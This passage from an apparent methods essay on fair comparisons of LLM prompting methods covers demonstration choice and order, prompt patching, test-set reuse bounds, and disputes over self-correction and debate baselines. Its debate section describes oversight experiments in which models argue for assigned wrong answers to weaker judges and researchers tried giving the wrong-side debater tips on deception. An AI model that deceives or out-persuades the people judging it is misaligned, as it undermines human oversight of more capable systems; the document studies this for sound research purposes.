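In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured separately how the choice of demonstrations and their order affect accuracy. For each task, they tested ten sets of demonstrations in ten orders each, using 500 test items. Averaged over models and tasks, the standard deviation of accuracy was 2.25 points between sets and 1.97 points between orders. For GPT-5-nano, the order mattered slightly more than the set (2.34 points against 1.98).

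These figures include some item noise. If the leftover variance is 0.08 per answer, as in the earlier pilot example, 500 items would add about 1.3 points of noise, and the true spreads would be nearer 1.9 and 1.5 points. Spreads of that size still matter when two conditions are only 2 or 3 points apart.

A team can also search for a good order of demonstrations. Li and colleagues scored up to 128 orders on a development set, meaning items used while writing prompts, and kept the best. On classification tasks, trying 16 to 32 orders was enough to reach 98 percent of the best order's accuracy. But the best order for one set of mathematics problems did about as well on another set as a random order.

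Results for stronger models depend on the task. In *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026), reordering the demonstrations for Google's Gemini Pro and Flash flipped at most 0.5 percent of results on mathematics problems but 32 to 54 percent on a programming test. The suggested reason is that a mathematics problem has one right answer, while many different programs can do the same job. Advice to a user is more like programming in this respect. However, these percentages, like the single-item figures in *Brittlebench*, don't measure the prompt spread.

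The number of demonstrations matters less in strong models. *TextReasoningBench* (2026) compared prompts with zero and four demonstrations. With four, GPT-5.2's classification scores typically rose by 1 to 3 percent, and by almost 4 percent on subjective tasks such as spotting sarcasm. Scores for Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, often rose by more than 10 percent, although one fell by about 4 percent. Steering and fine-tuning require access to a model's weights, so researchers often test them on small open models. A baseline without demonstrations is probably at the greatest disadvantage on these models.

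A baseline without demonstrations may also be less stable. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reports that sensitivity to wording dropped substantially once the prompt contained a single example. But demonstrations don't always help. *TraceLLM* (2026), a study of tracing software requirements, selected demonstrations at random with five different seeds, and some sets did significantly better than no demonstrations while others did worse.

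Giving both conditions three demonstrations doesn't make them equal either. A self-critique demonstration contains a draft, a critique and a rewrite, so it shows the model a bad answer and explains what is wrong with it, while a baseline demonstration shows only a question and a good answer. Who writes the demonstrations also matters. Someone who has read the test questions will tend to write similar ones, and someone who wrote the judge prompt knows what scores well. If either of them writes demonstrations only for the proposed method, the baseline doesn't get the same advantage.

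### Examples used for selection are data too

Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, pointed out that researchers had often chosen few-shot prompts by scoring candidates on many other labelled examples, so a prompt with five demonstrations may have taken far more than five examples to choose. They asked how well a team could choose a prompt using only those five.

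Their main experiment covered nine models and 41 kinds of factual question, with about 12 candidate wordings for each kind. To score a wording, they hid each of the five examples in turn and checked how well the model predicted its answer from the other four. They averaged the results over all 120 orders of the five examples. The wordings they chose this way scored 5 to 7 points below the best wording and closed only 20 to 40 percent of the gap between an average wording and the best.

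Perez and colleagues picked the best wording by its score on the test items, so part of that gap is winner's curse. They were also choosing wordings rather than demonstrations, but their accounting rule applies to both. Under that rule, every example that influenced a decision counts as data the method used. If a team picks three demonstrations by their scores on 200 labelled questions, its method has used all 200, and a fair baseline should be allowed to use them too.

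### Does one demonstration undo inverse scaling?

Inverse scaling means that larger models do worse at a task than smaller ones. McKenzie and colleagues ran a public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, to find such tasks, and gave prizes to 11 of 99 submissions. One winner, Redefine, tells the model to treat π as 462 and then asks for its first digit. Larger models were more likely than smaller ones to answer 3 instead of 4.

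Wei, Tay and Le (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested the contest's tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had about five times as much training compute as any model in the contest. The first version of their paper covered four tasks and changed the prompts so that each had at least one demonstration and Hindsight Neglect had three instead of ten. A demonstration gives a strong hint about what the task is, and removing misleading demonstrations removes the supposed cause of the failure. After feedback from one of the contest's organisers, they used the contest's own data and protocol for their main results and reported the effect of an added demonstration separately.

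With the contest's prompts, accuracy on six of the 11 tasks was U-shaped, falling as models grew and then rising again. Accuracy on a seventh rose throughout, and the other four still showed inverse scaling. McKenzie and colleagues write that performance started to improve on seven of the 11, which matches if they count the steadily rising task with the six. They add that the larger PaLM models still did worse than the small ones on three of the U-shaped tasks. The same is true of a fourth, Modus Tollens, where accuracy was 100 percent in the smallest model and 76 percent in the largest, so accuracy ended higher than it began on only two of the six.

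Wei and colleagues then added one demonstration to each prompt. Of the four tasks that had still shown inverse scaling, scaling became U-shaped on three and flat on Redefine. The table gives accuracy in percent for the smallest and largest PaLM models on three of those tasks and on Sig Figs, a task that involves rounding numbers to a given number of significant figures.

| Task | No added demonstration | One random demonstration | One hand-written demonstration | Hand-written, with reasoning |
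|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redefine | 71.5 → 44.1 | 64.8 → 69.1 | 69.3 → 65.3 | 47.8 → 71.4 |
| Into the Unknown | 50.4 → 36.7 | 49.3 → 47.9 | 52.2 → 47.5 | 47.4 → 83.4 |
| Pattern Match Suppression | 4.8 → 0.1 | 2.7 → 24.4 | 2.8 → 0.2 | 1.8 → 52.2 |
| Sig Figs | 40.8 → 59.9 | 41.2 → 74.2 | 40.2 → 72.8 | 31.6 → 32.5 |

The random demonstrations came from the contest's data, with a new one for each test question, while the hand-written one stayed the same. On Pattern Match Suppression, which asks the model to break a repeating pattern, the largest model reached 24.4 percent with random demonstrations and 0.2 percent with the hand-written one. A team that had tried only the hand-written demonstration would have concluded that demonstrations don't help. Random draws from the test data aren't neutral either, because many of these tasks follow a template, so the demonstration closely resembles the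 question.

"U-shaped" can also describe a modest recovery. On Into the Unknown, where the model must choose which of two facts would help answer a question, the largest model scored 47.9 percent with a random demonstration, below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

The two teams interpreted the results differently. Wei and colleagues argued in the first version of their paper that inverse scaling is a property of a task and a prompt together, so the term "inverse scaling task" is incomplete. McKenzie and colleagues accept that some trends reverse and conclude that trends in small models are a poor guide to larger ones, in either direction. They had also tried up to 72 demonstrations on models from Anthropic and DeepMind. The trends improved on most tasks, but on Sig Figs the demonstrations harmed every model they tested, whereas a single demonstration raised the largest PaLM from 59.9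 to 74.2 percent.

PaLM's results with unchanged prompts are good evidence against a forecast that performance on all these tasks would keep getting worse as models grew. The demonstration results don't refute the original finding, because most of the contest's tasks measured what models do without an example. They show that large models can do some of these tasks once they see what is wanted, so the question becomes how models interpret the prompt rather than whether they can do the task. Wei and colleagues name remedies that need no demonstrations as a direction for future research. The result without a demonstration is the relevant one for someone who types a request without an example. On Redefine, the choice determines which model scores higher, since the smallest PaLM leads the largest by 27 points without an example and trails it by 4 with a random one.

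### Can three demonstrations replace alignment tuning?

A base model has learned only to continue text, and developers normally use fine-tuning and human feedback to turn it into an assistant. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) compared base models with their tuned versions token by token. The tuned model chose the base model's top-ranked token 77.7 percent of the time, and the two differed most on stylistic words, such as "However" and "Thank", and on safety disclaimers.

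Their method, URIAL, therefore tries to supply the style through the prompt, which consists of a system prompt and three fixed demonstrations given to a base model. The demonstration answers open warmly, use numbered points where suitable and end with a friendly summary. In one, the user asks for ways to torture a friend who stole money, and the answer offers comfort, explains the ethical problem and suggests better options.

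GPT-4 and ChatGPT rated responses to 1,000 test instructions from 1 to 5 on qualities including helpfulness, engagement and safety. URIAL scored higher than the tuned versions of Mistral-7B (4.63 to 4.44) and Llama-2-70B (4.74 to 4.67), but lower than the tuned version of Llama-2-7B (4.33 to 4.47). Llama-2-7B scored only 3.18 with demonstrations in a plain style, but these came without the system prompt, so the comparison does not isolate style. Lin and colleagues also tried one other set of three examples, which scored 4.64 on Mistral-7B, and took this as a sign of robustness, but two sets are too few to estimate how much scores vary between sets.

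In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested URIAL on more base models with MT-Bench. In this benchmark, GPT-4 gives scores out of 10 to a model's first answer and its answer to a follow-up question.

| Base model | First answer: URIAL | First answer: tuned | Follow-up: URIAL | Follow-up: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
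| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

On first answers, URIAL won only with the two base models for which Lin and colleagues had reported a win, and lost with the other seven. On follow-up questions it lost with all nine, probably partly because the demonstrations contained no follow-up questions. When Zhao and colleagues added a second turn to each example, Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still well below the tuned model's 7.73.

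Some of URIAL's success came from decoding settings, which control how a program picks each next token. URIAL always took the most likely token and penalised repetition. With those settings, the base model Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on first answers without demonstrations, against 7.00 with URIAL. More random settings could hurt the base model badly but hardly affected the tuned one. A team that ran URIAL with URIAL's settings and the bare model with more random ones would mistake an effect of decoding for an effect of the demonstrations. Decoding can't explain all of URIAL's success, because Lin and colleagues always took the most likely token for every model, and Llama-2-70B still scored only 3.33 on their test without URIAL, against 4.74 with it.

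Much of the gain from the demonstrations came from showing the model what answers look like. On Llama-3.1-8B, Zhao and colleagues measured scores of 6.25 with no examples, 6.95 with the three full examples and 6.83 with the three answers alone. Pairing each question with another question's answer lowered the score to 5.69.

Which three examples were used mattered less than which collection they came from. Across five random draws, sets of three examples from SkillMix, a carefully made collection of 4,000, matched URIAL on Mistral-7B-v0.2 and on average beat it on Llama-3.1-8B. Random sets from a lower-quality collection did worse than URIAL.

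Zhao and colleagues also searched for better examples by trying 100 SkillMix items as a fourth demonstration, keeping the one with the best MT-Bench score, and repeating the process for a fifth and a sixth. The first addition raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 6.95 to 7.61, and the next two raised it to 7.81. These scores are somewhat inflated because they came from the same questions as the search, although a different GPT-4 model judged the answers. AlpacaEval 2.0 was a better check because it uses a separate set of instructions. On it, the first added example raised Llama's win rate from 7.28 to 8.61 percent but lowered Mistral's from 8.22 to 7.53 percent, even though Mistral had gained half a point on MT-Bench.

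The official tuned models were trained on far more than three examples. To make the comparison more even, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned base models on the same number of SkillMix examples as they put in the prompt. On first answers, prompting and fine-tuning were about equal on Mistral up to 50 examples, and prompting did better on Llama between 3 and 30. Fine-tuning was clearly better on follow-ups. Three good demonstrations can therefore rival tuning on single questions when the tuned model is weak or was tuned on equally few examples, but they do not rival it in general.

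There is less evidence on safety. Zhao and colleagues did not study safety tasks, so the evidence comes from the 200 harmful requests in the original test. One of URIAL's three demonstrations shows how to answer such a request.

### Drawing both conditions from one pool

The imaginary team can avoid most of these problems by taking the demonstrations for both conditions from a single pool:

1. Someone who has seen neither the test questions nor the judge prompt writes about 40 examples from a description of the task. In half of them the user is right.
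2. A second person removes any example that closely resembles a test question. The team then fixes the pool and the number of demonstrations per prompt.
3. Each example gets two versions with the same question and the same final answer. The self-critique version adds a draft and a critique.
4. The team draws sets at random, shuffles each set, records the seeds, and uses the same set in the same order for both conditions.
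5. It runs both conditions on the same test items and reports the gap for every draw.

Suppose self-critique leads by 5, 1, 7, 3, −1, 6, 4 and 3 points in eight draws of demonstrations. The average lead is 3.5 points and the standard deviation is 2.6, so the standard error is 2.6/√8, or 0.9. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.3 to 5.7 points. It accounts for variation from the choice of demonstrations but not from the choice of test items, which all eight draws share. With a single draw, the team could have reported a 7-point win or a 1-point loss.

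*Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* recommends at least four draws for a judge's demonstrations. Four draws will reveal a large dependence on the examples but show its size only roughly, since even ten prompts left a wide interval in the pilot. The team should also randomly draw any demonstrations in the judge prompt, with equal numbers of each verdict.

Random draws cannot correct a bias in the pool. If its author writes in a style that the judge scores highly, every set drawn from it will have that style. A second pool by another author would show how much this affects the results. The critiques also give the model information that the baseline lacks. The team can test their effect with a third condition, in which the prompt includes the full self-critique examples but the model answers in one step. If that condition does as well as self-critique, any gain over the baseline comes mostly from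 the examples rather than the procedure.

Averaging over random draws of demonstrations shows how the methods compare under typical prompts. To compare the methods at their best, a team has to select demonstrations, by hand or with a search program. It should run the same search for both methods on development items, then score each method with its best demonstrations on questions not used in the search.

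## Revising prompts after seeing failures

A team can draw its demonstrations at random, but it usually writes its instructions by trial and error. In *prompt patching*, someone reads a model's failures and edits the prompt to prevent them, often by adding a sentence, then runs it again, usually for several rounds. This is a sensible way to build a product, but in a comparison of methods, patching alone can determine which method wins.

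Suppose the team has 200 test questions. The plain instruction keeps 78 percent of answers free of sycophancy, and self-critique keeps 74 percent. The team expected self-critique to do better, so it reads the 52 failures and finds the model defending its own drafts. It adds "Do not defend the draft", and the score rises to 79. Many of the remaining failures involve users who show off a business plan, so the team adds "If the user shares a business plan, name its largest financial risk", and the score rises to 83. A third patch, which asks for a verdict before any praise, lowers the score to 82, so the team removes it. A fourth tells the model to treat a plea for reassurance as a request for an assessment, and the score rises to 85. That result looks right to the team, so it stops revising and reports a 7-point advantage for self-critique.

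Each of those edits was reasonable, but the comparison is now biased in three ways. The most obvious is that self-critique got four rounds of revision and the plain instruction got none. The patches about business plans and reassurance are unrelated to self-critique and would probably have helped the plain instruction too.

The patches also reflect the particular test items. If 30 of the 200 questions involve business plans, one sentence about business plans can affect 15 percent of the score, however rarely real users bring them up. According to *TextReg* (2026), overfitted prompts often grow longer and collect narrow instructions that fit particular samples. It adds that such a prompt may still do well on new items from the same source but fail on related tasks from elsewhere. New questions from the team's own collection would involve business plans just as often, so they would not expose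 this patch, but questions from a different collection might.

Finally, the stopping point depends on the result. Suppose the patches did nothing, but each rerun had a 10 percent chance of showing a satisfying lead by luck. If the reruns were independent, a team willing to rerun the comparison up to ten times would have a probability of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent, of seeing at least one such lead.

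*From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (2026) calls this way of working "manual overfitting", because the writer fits the prompt to a handful of visible inputs and never checks it on others. The term covers the problem with the items and the stopping point, but not the unequal work put into different methods' prompts, which is harder to fix.

### How one debate study developed its prompts

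*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) describes its prompt development in some detail. The study tested debate on questions about short stories, which the debaters could read and quote but the judge could not. In the baseline, called consultancy, a single model argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time.

They revised the debater and consultant prompts repeatedly while keeping the judge fixed, and compared candidate debater prompts in tournaments. One tournament had four debater prompts, built up from a stripped-down version by adding a private space for thinking, a judging rubric, and a message in which the model confirms its assigned answer. The prompts competed on 291 questions, and each received an Elo rating, the measure of skill used in chess. The thinking space helped both Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo.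 The rubric helped Claude slightly but didn't help GPT-4-Turbo.

The researchers chose prompts for their persuasiveness rather than for the judge's accuracy. Models that have to defend a wrong answer often concede, which gives the right answer away, so a prompt that provokes concessions raises accuracy without making debate better. Rewording a small part of the consultant prompt led to concessions on an extra 3 percent of the questions. The researchers also tried giving the debater with the wrong answer separate tips on deception. Accuracy went up, but usually because that debater admitted to defending the wrong answer, so the researchers went back to one prompt for both sides.

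They first tested revisions on Claude 2, but some did not carry over to GPT-4-Turbo, so they switched to revising on both models at once to avoid overfitting to either.

This procedure is much more careful than the imaginary team's. The researchers revised the prompts for both conditions, and they didn't keep a prompt merely because it widened the gap in accuracy. Working on two models eliminated changes that suited only one. The tournaments also used different questions from the 400 on which the researchers then measured the accuracy of model judges.

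Debate still seems to have received more attention than consultancy, at least in Khan and colleagues' experiments with human judges. Their dated list of these experiments includes seven small ones before the main test. The third introduced a debater prompt that encouraged more conflict, the fourth ran only debates, the sixth introduced another new debater prompt, and the seventh introduced a new consultant prompt. In describing their work with model judges, they do not say how many attempts they made for each role.

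Even equal work on the two prompts would have had unequal effects, because in their results more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. Revising both prompts to make the models more persuasive therefore widens the gap in accuracy. This suits a study of what happens as models get better at persuading people, but the baseline did not receive the prompt that would have given it the best accuracy.

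The researchers also revised the judge prompt periodically, after improving the debaters. With early versions, the judge accepted invented quotations as readily as ones that a program had matched to the story. The researchers added explicit instructions about quotations and tested them by altering the quotations of the correct or the incorrect debater. This change was clearly needed, but the researchers held the judge constant only while revising the other prompts, and a judge prompt refined on debates may suit debates better than consultancies.

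Using the same judge in both conditions does not rule this out. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, found that before fine-tuning, their GPT-4-Turbo judge sided with the consultant 72 percent of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time. That tendency hurts consultancy but matters much less in debate, where the judge hears both sides. They fine-tuned the judge to correct it. They also based their prompt templates on those of Khan and colleagues, so one project's revisions can affect the next.

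### What reusing a test set can cost

The size of the winner's curse depends on how many prompts a team tries and what the team learns between prompts.

Start with a single prompt that the team fixed before seeing any results. Hoeffding's inequality says that the probability of its score on *n* items exceeding its true score by more than ε is at most exp(−2ε²*n*). With *k* such prompts, the probability that this happens to any of them is at most *k* times as large. Setting *k* exp(−2ε²*n*) equal to 0.05 and solving for ε gives

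ε = √(ln(*k*/0.05) / 2*n*).

With 1,000 items, we can be 95 percent confident that a measured score exceeds the true score by at most 3.9 points for one prompt, or 5.5 points for the best of 20. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) gives a two-sided version that also covers scores that are too low, which raises the limit for the best of 20 to 5.8 points. The average overstatement can be much smaller than these limits. If 20 prompts all had a true score of 80 percent and independent noise, the best would look only about 2.4 points too good on average.

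The formula no longer applies with *k* = 20 once earlier results influence later prompts. Suppose that after each round the team learns only whether to keep or discard the latest patch. The first prompt is fixed, but there are two possible second prompts, four possible third prompts, and so on, with the number doubling each round. Over 20 rounds, there are 2²⁰ − 1 prompts the team could have written, about a million, even though it wrote only 20. The bound has to cover all of them, so it rises to 9.2 points.

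If everything an analyst has learned from the data fits into *k* bits, that information can lead to at most 2^*k* different next steps, so the probability of a misleading result grows by a factor of at most 2^*k* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015, *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*). The table applies this general rule to 20 rounds with different amounts of feedback.

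| What the team learns after each round | Prompts it could reach | Bound, 1,000 items | Bound, 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing until the end | 20 | 5.5 points | 12.2 points |
| Keep or discard | about a million | 9.2 points | 20.5 points |
| The score, to the nearest percentage point | about 10³⁸ | 21.3 points | 47.6 points |
| Which items failed | too many to count usefully | none | none |

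Prompt patching belongs in the last row of the table. With 1,000 test items, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of failures, and someone who reads the failures can also copy their content into the prompt. After a few rounds of patching, the bound exceeds 100 points.

Both papers propose limiting the feedback instead of the number of attempts. In Dwork and colleagues' Thresholdout, analysts explore one dataset freely and use a program to check their findings on a second, hidden dataset. If the two results are close, the program only confirms that. Otherwise it returns the hidden dataset's result with random noise added. The Ladder, designed for competition leaderboards, publishes a rounded score only when a submission beats the competitor's previous best by a set margin. Since no score can exceed 100 percent, the leaderboard can show only a limited number of improvements, and its maximum error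 grows very slowly with the number of submissions.

A team revising a prompt could give a second set of items to a colleague, who tests each revision on them and answers only "keep" or "discard". The team would still need other items whose failures it can read.

Another type of bound holds even for someone who has read every failure, because it depends on the finished prompt and not on how anyone found it. Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, limit the optimism to

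√((−ln *P* + ln(*n*/δ) + 2) / (2*n* − 1)),

where *P* is the probability that a language model assigns to the prompt's text and δ is 0.05 for 95 percent confidence. Short, ordinary prompts have a higher *P* and so a tighter bound. For a prompt of 100 tokens with an average probability of one in 20 each, tested on 1,000 items, the bound is 39 points. That is valid but not much help. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion: scores carry over to new data when the items far outnumber the tokens in the prompt, and may not when the prompt is long relative to the dataset.

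### How much tuned prompts overfit in practice

All these bounds allow for the worst case, and researchers usually do far better. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested whether almost ten years of competition had overfitted image classifiers to the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets. They repeated the original collection procedures to build new test sets. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

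Each extra point on the old test set went with 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set, and the ranking hardly changed. If tuning on the old images had caused the drop, the later models should have gained little on the new ones, because they came from longer tuning on the same test set. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that overfitting was an unlikely explanation. Blum and Hardt also found little overfitting in the submissions to a real competition, although a deliberate attack could quickly inflate scores on an ordinary leaderboard.

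Akinwande and colleagues found the same for prompts. They studied CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them to short descriptions such as "This is a dog". Hand-written prompts for ImageNet had an error of 24.3 percent on the training images and 25.6 percent on new ones, where the upper bound on the error for new images was 31.9 percent. They also wrote a search program to mimic a prompt engineer who tries every possible word. On CIFAR-10, its prompts had an error of 2.3 percent on the training images and 2.8 percent on new ones.

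But those results come from large sets of images. When the same program had only 20 images for each of CIFAR-10's ten classes, the error was 2.0 percent on those 200 images and 13.8 percent on new ones. A person would try far fewer words than the program did, but the imaginary team also has 200 items.

Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) provide some direct evidence from language models in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*. They tuned prompts for detecting hate speech on at most 160 examples. The prompt tuned for accuracy had an error rate of 8.7 percent on the tuning examples and 14.1 percent on new ones. The hand-written prompt "Does this input contain hate speech?" had an error rate of 14.5 percent on new examples, so almost none of the tuned prompt's apparent gain carried over to them. When they also penalised unlikely wordings, the search found "Is this hate speech?", which had an error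 rate of 11.2 percent.

The experiment closest to patching is in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Mitra and Mahmud, 2026), where GPT-5 read the failures of two smaller models and rewrote the prompt, for up to three rounds. Across the 17 runs that ended with a changed prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on the validation items, which the process had used, and by 5.2 points on unseen test items, so the gain was about a third smaller on unseen items. In one legal task, accuracy on 25 validation items rose from 76 to 96 percent, but the number of correct answers on 49 test items rose only from 35 to 36, because the new prompt fixed seven items and broke six. When the researchers deliberately showed GPT-5 the test items as feedback, accuracy on those items was 95.3 percent, compared with 73.4 percent when they withheld them.

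Results elsewhere vary widely:

- In *MAGE* (2026), prompts that a program had revised using 30 examples scored 34.0 percent, against 62.4 percent for the prompt it started from.
- In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), a revised prompt raised the average reward from 0.702 to 0.781 on 500 tasks about new topics, although the gain on the 24 validation tasks had been larger.
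- In *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction to prompt, model, and schema* (2026), revising prompts on 150 hospital notes left almost no gap in agreement scores between those notes and 150 others.

Short prompts tuned on thousands of items probably overfit very little, while prompts tuned on a few dozen may overfit badly or hardly at all. A team can only tell how badly a prompt has overfit by testing it on items it did not use for tuning.

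Even with little overfitting, the imaginary team's comparison would still be unfair, because the advantage from working more on one prompt carries over to new questions. Mitra and Mahmud tested a task in which a model rewrites a user's private request so that it reveals no personal details to an outside model. Three rounds of prompt revision raised GPT-4.1 Mini's success on unseen requests from 44.7 to 71.1 percent, a slightly larger gain than on the validation set. If someone had presented the revised prompt as a new privacy method and the original as its baseline, a clean test set would have shown a 26-point lead that came entirely from the revisions.

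### Rules for patching

The team does not have to give up patching. It can read failures and still run a useful comparison if it follows four rules.

A team that revises prompts after seeing failures should keep a **development set** and a **final test set**. The team reads failures only in the development set, and nobody on the team sees the final test items until the prompts are finalized. If the team looks at the final results and then revises the prompts again, those items become development items, and the team needs new test items. The development set also should not be tiny. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts tied on 24 development items, with 16 correct each, and then scored 8.34 points apart on 120 new ones. If possible, part of the final test set should come from a different source, to catch revisions that only work on the team's own collection.

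The team should log every prompt it tries, including those it abandons, with the date, condition, full text, reason for the change, model version and score. Readers can then count the attempts for each condition and estimate how much selection could have contributed to the result. The log should also cover the judge prompt. If the judge prompt changes, the team must regrade both conditions, because the older scores are no longer comparable.

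**The team should set a stopping rule before it starts revising prompts.** It might allow five rounds, or stop after two rounds in a row that gain less than a point on the development set. The rule should be the same for both conditions and should not depend on the gap between them. The final test set should play no part in the rule, because Dwork and colleagues list checking a stopping condition among the ways analysts reuse held-out data.

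**Teams should try each patch on every condition where it makes sense.** Here is how the log might have looked if the team had done this, with invented development-set scores.

| Round | Patch | Source of the failures | Self-critique | Plain instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | First drafts | – | 74 | 78 |
| 1 | Do not defend the draft | Self-critique | 79, kept | Does not apply |
| 2 | Name the largest risk in a business plan | Self-critique | 83, kept | 80, kept |
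| 3 | Give a verdict before any praise | Self-critique | 82, dropped | 81, kept |
| 4 | Treat a plea for reassurance as a request for an assessment | Self-critique | 85, kept | 82, kept |
| 5 | Do not soften a correction with an apology | Plain instruction | 85, dropped | 84, kept |

Self-critique now leads by 1 point instead of 7. Each condition keeps only the patches that help it, since the same sentence can help one and hurt the other. The patch about defending the draft stays with self-critique because the plain instruction has no draft to defend, and any gain from the patch fairly counts as part of making self-critique work. The fifth round matters because the plain instruction also has failures of its own. Self-critique's patches will not fix those, so someone has to read the plain instruction's answers too.

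## Baselines that got worse prompts

In the imaginary team's comparison, self-critique's lead over the plain instruction shrank from 7 points to 1 once the plain instruction received the same patches. Published results can shrink in the same way. Disputes over self-correction, debate and activation steering have all been partly about how well the losing method was set up. In the first two, rewriting a prompt reversed or halved the reported advantage.

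### Self-correction and the missing instruction

Self-Refine (Madaan et al., 2023) works much like the imaginary team's self-critique. In one test, the model had to write coherent sentences using all of the 20 to 30 concepts it was given. The score was concept coverage, the percentage of concepts that appeared in the text. A single answer scored 44.0 and a self-corrected one 67.0.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that the prompt for the first draft did not clearly tell the model to include every concept. The feedback prompt, which only self-correction used, asked the model to find missing concepts, so the model learned what raised its score only in the self-correction condition.

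They added the sentence "Write a reasonable paragraph that includes *ALL* of the above concepts" to the first prompt. The table shows GPT-3.5's concept coverage with and without that sentence.

| First prompt | Single answer | After self-correction | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 53.0 | 61.1 | +8.1 |
| With the added sentence | 81.8 | 75.1 | −6.7 |

The added sentence raised the score of a single answer by 28.8 points, more than the 23 points self-correction gained in the original study. With the fuller prompt, self-correction lowered coverage, although it used seven model calls and the baseline used one. The first row repeats the original experiment with the original prompts. Self-correction still helped there, but by 8.1 points instead of 23. A different version of the model may explain the smaller gain.

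Madaan and colleagues could reply that writing with required concepts was only one of their tasks, and that Huang and colleagues report this repair for that task alone. Huang and colleagues also improved the first prompt but kept the old feedback prompt, which Madaan's team had written for much weaker drafts. When a draft already covers 82 percent of the concepts, the rewrite has to add the few missing ones without losing the others, and a feedback prompt with that instruction might have done better. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that most of the original gain came from information missing from the first prompt, but weaker evidence that self-correction harms this kind of writing.

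Another possible reply is that real users often forget to state a requirement, and a review step could catch the omission. But in this test, the researchers put the requirement into the feedback prompt themselves. To support this reply, someone would have to write the feedback prompt without knowing the scoring rule.

#### Reasoning, safety and newer models

Huang and colleagues claim more broadly that self-correction without outside feedback does not improve a model's answers on reasoning tasks and often makes them worse. They tried three feedback prompts on two models, with 200 questions per test. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after one round.

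| Feedback prompt | GPT-4-Turbo, mathematics | GPT-4-Turbo, common sense | Llama-2, mathematics | Llama-2, common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (single answer) | 91.5 | 84.0 | 62.0 | 64.0 |
| Assume the answer may be right or wrong; report serious problems | 88.0 | 81.5 | 43.5 | 37.5 |
| Decide whether the answer is correct; if not, find the problems | 90.0 | 74.5 | 46.5 | 26.0 |
| Verify the answer and explain | 91.0 | 81.5 | 58.0 | 24.0 |

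Every prompt lowered every score, so a single unlucky wording is unlikely to have caused the result. The size of the loss still depended heavily on wording. Llama-2 lost 4 points in mathematics with one prompt and 18.5 with another. GPT-4-Turbo's losses in mathematics were one to seven questions out of 200, which is good evidence against a large gain but weak evidence of harm.

A feedback prompt can also put self-correction at a disadvantage. GPT-3.5's accuracy on the common-sense questions fell from 75.8 to 38.1 percent after one round of self-correction. In the examples Huang and colleagues print, they ask GPT-3.5 to find problems with its answer, which implies that there are some. They suggest that the prompt pushed the model towards other plausible options. Earlier studies had reported large gains on such questions, but they used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. When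 the correct answers were used in this way, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose to 89.7 percent.

Huang and colleagues exempt safety and style from their conclusion. They point to earlier work in which self-correction made answers safer or changed their style, and suggest that models can recognise an inappropriate answer more easily than a mistake in their own reasoning. Sycophancy falls between these two kinds of error. A model can probably detect flattery in its draft, but it needs knowledge of tax law to detect that it has wrongly agreed with a user about it.

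The exemption doesn't cover the advice about prompts. Huang and colleagues say that any requirement that is easy to state belongs in the first prompt, and one of their examples is the style requirement that the text sound positive. They also ask researchers to put equal effort into the prompts for the first answer and for the correction. If the imaginary team uses the critique prompt to tell the model to look for praise before the verdict, the team should mention such praise in the plain instruction too.

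The finding about reasoning comes from 2023 models, and newer ones are better at checking answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five newer models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, on programming problems and logic puzzles. The models solved 60 to 74 percent of the problems and correctly classified 76 to 91 percent of the proposed answers they checked. Approving every answer would have scored only about as high as the solve rate, so the models did more than approve everything. The study did not ask them to rewrite their answers, so it shows that they are better at checking, which self-correction requires, but not that self-correction now works. Many recent models also reason at length before they answer and may catch mistakes on the way, which makes a single answer a stronger baseline than it was in 2023.

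### A judge prompt that held consultancy back

Elasky and colleagues collected those figures to compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer without an opponent. In both, a weaker model judges a stronger model's answer. The weaker judge stands in for people who may one day have to oversee systems more capable than themselves.

Earlier results were mixed. Khan and colleagues found that debate helped a judge who could not read the story. A debater can help such a judge by quoting the right passage. Kenton and colleagues, also in 2024, tested weaker judges on tasks including mathematics, coding and logic. Elasky and colleagues describe the effects of debate as weak or absent in settings where the judge could see all the information, as it can in their own study.

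Their experiment works as follows:

1. A strong model, the proposer, answers a problem. The same answer goes into every condition.
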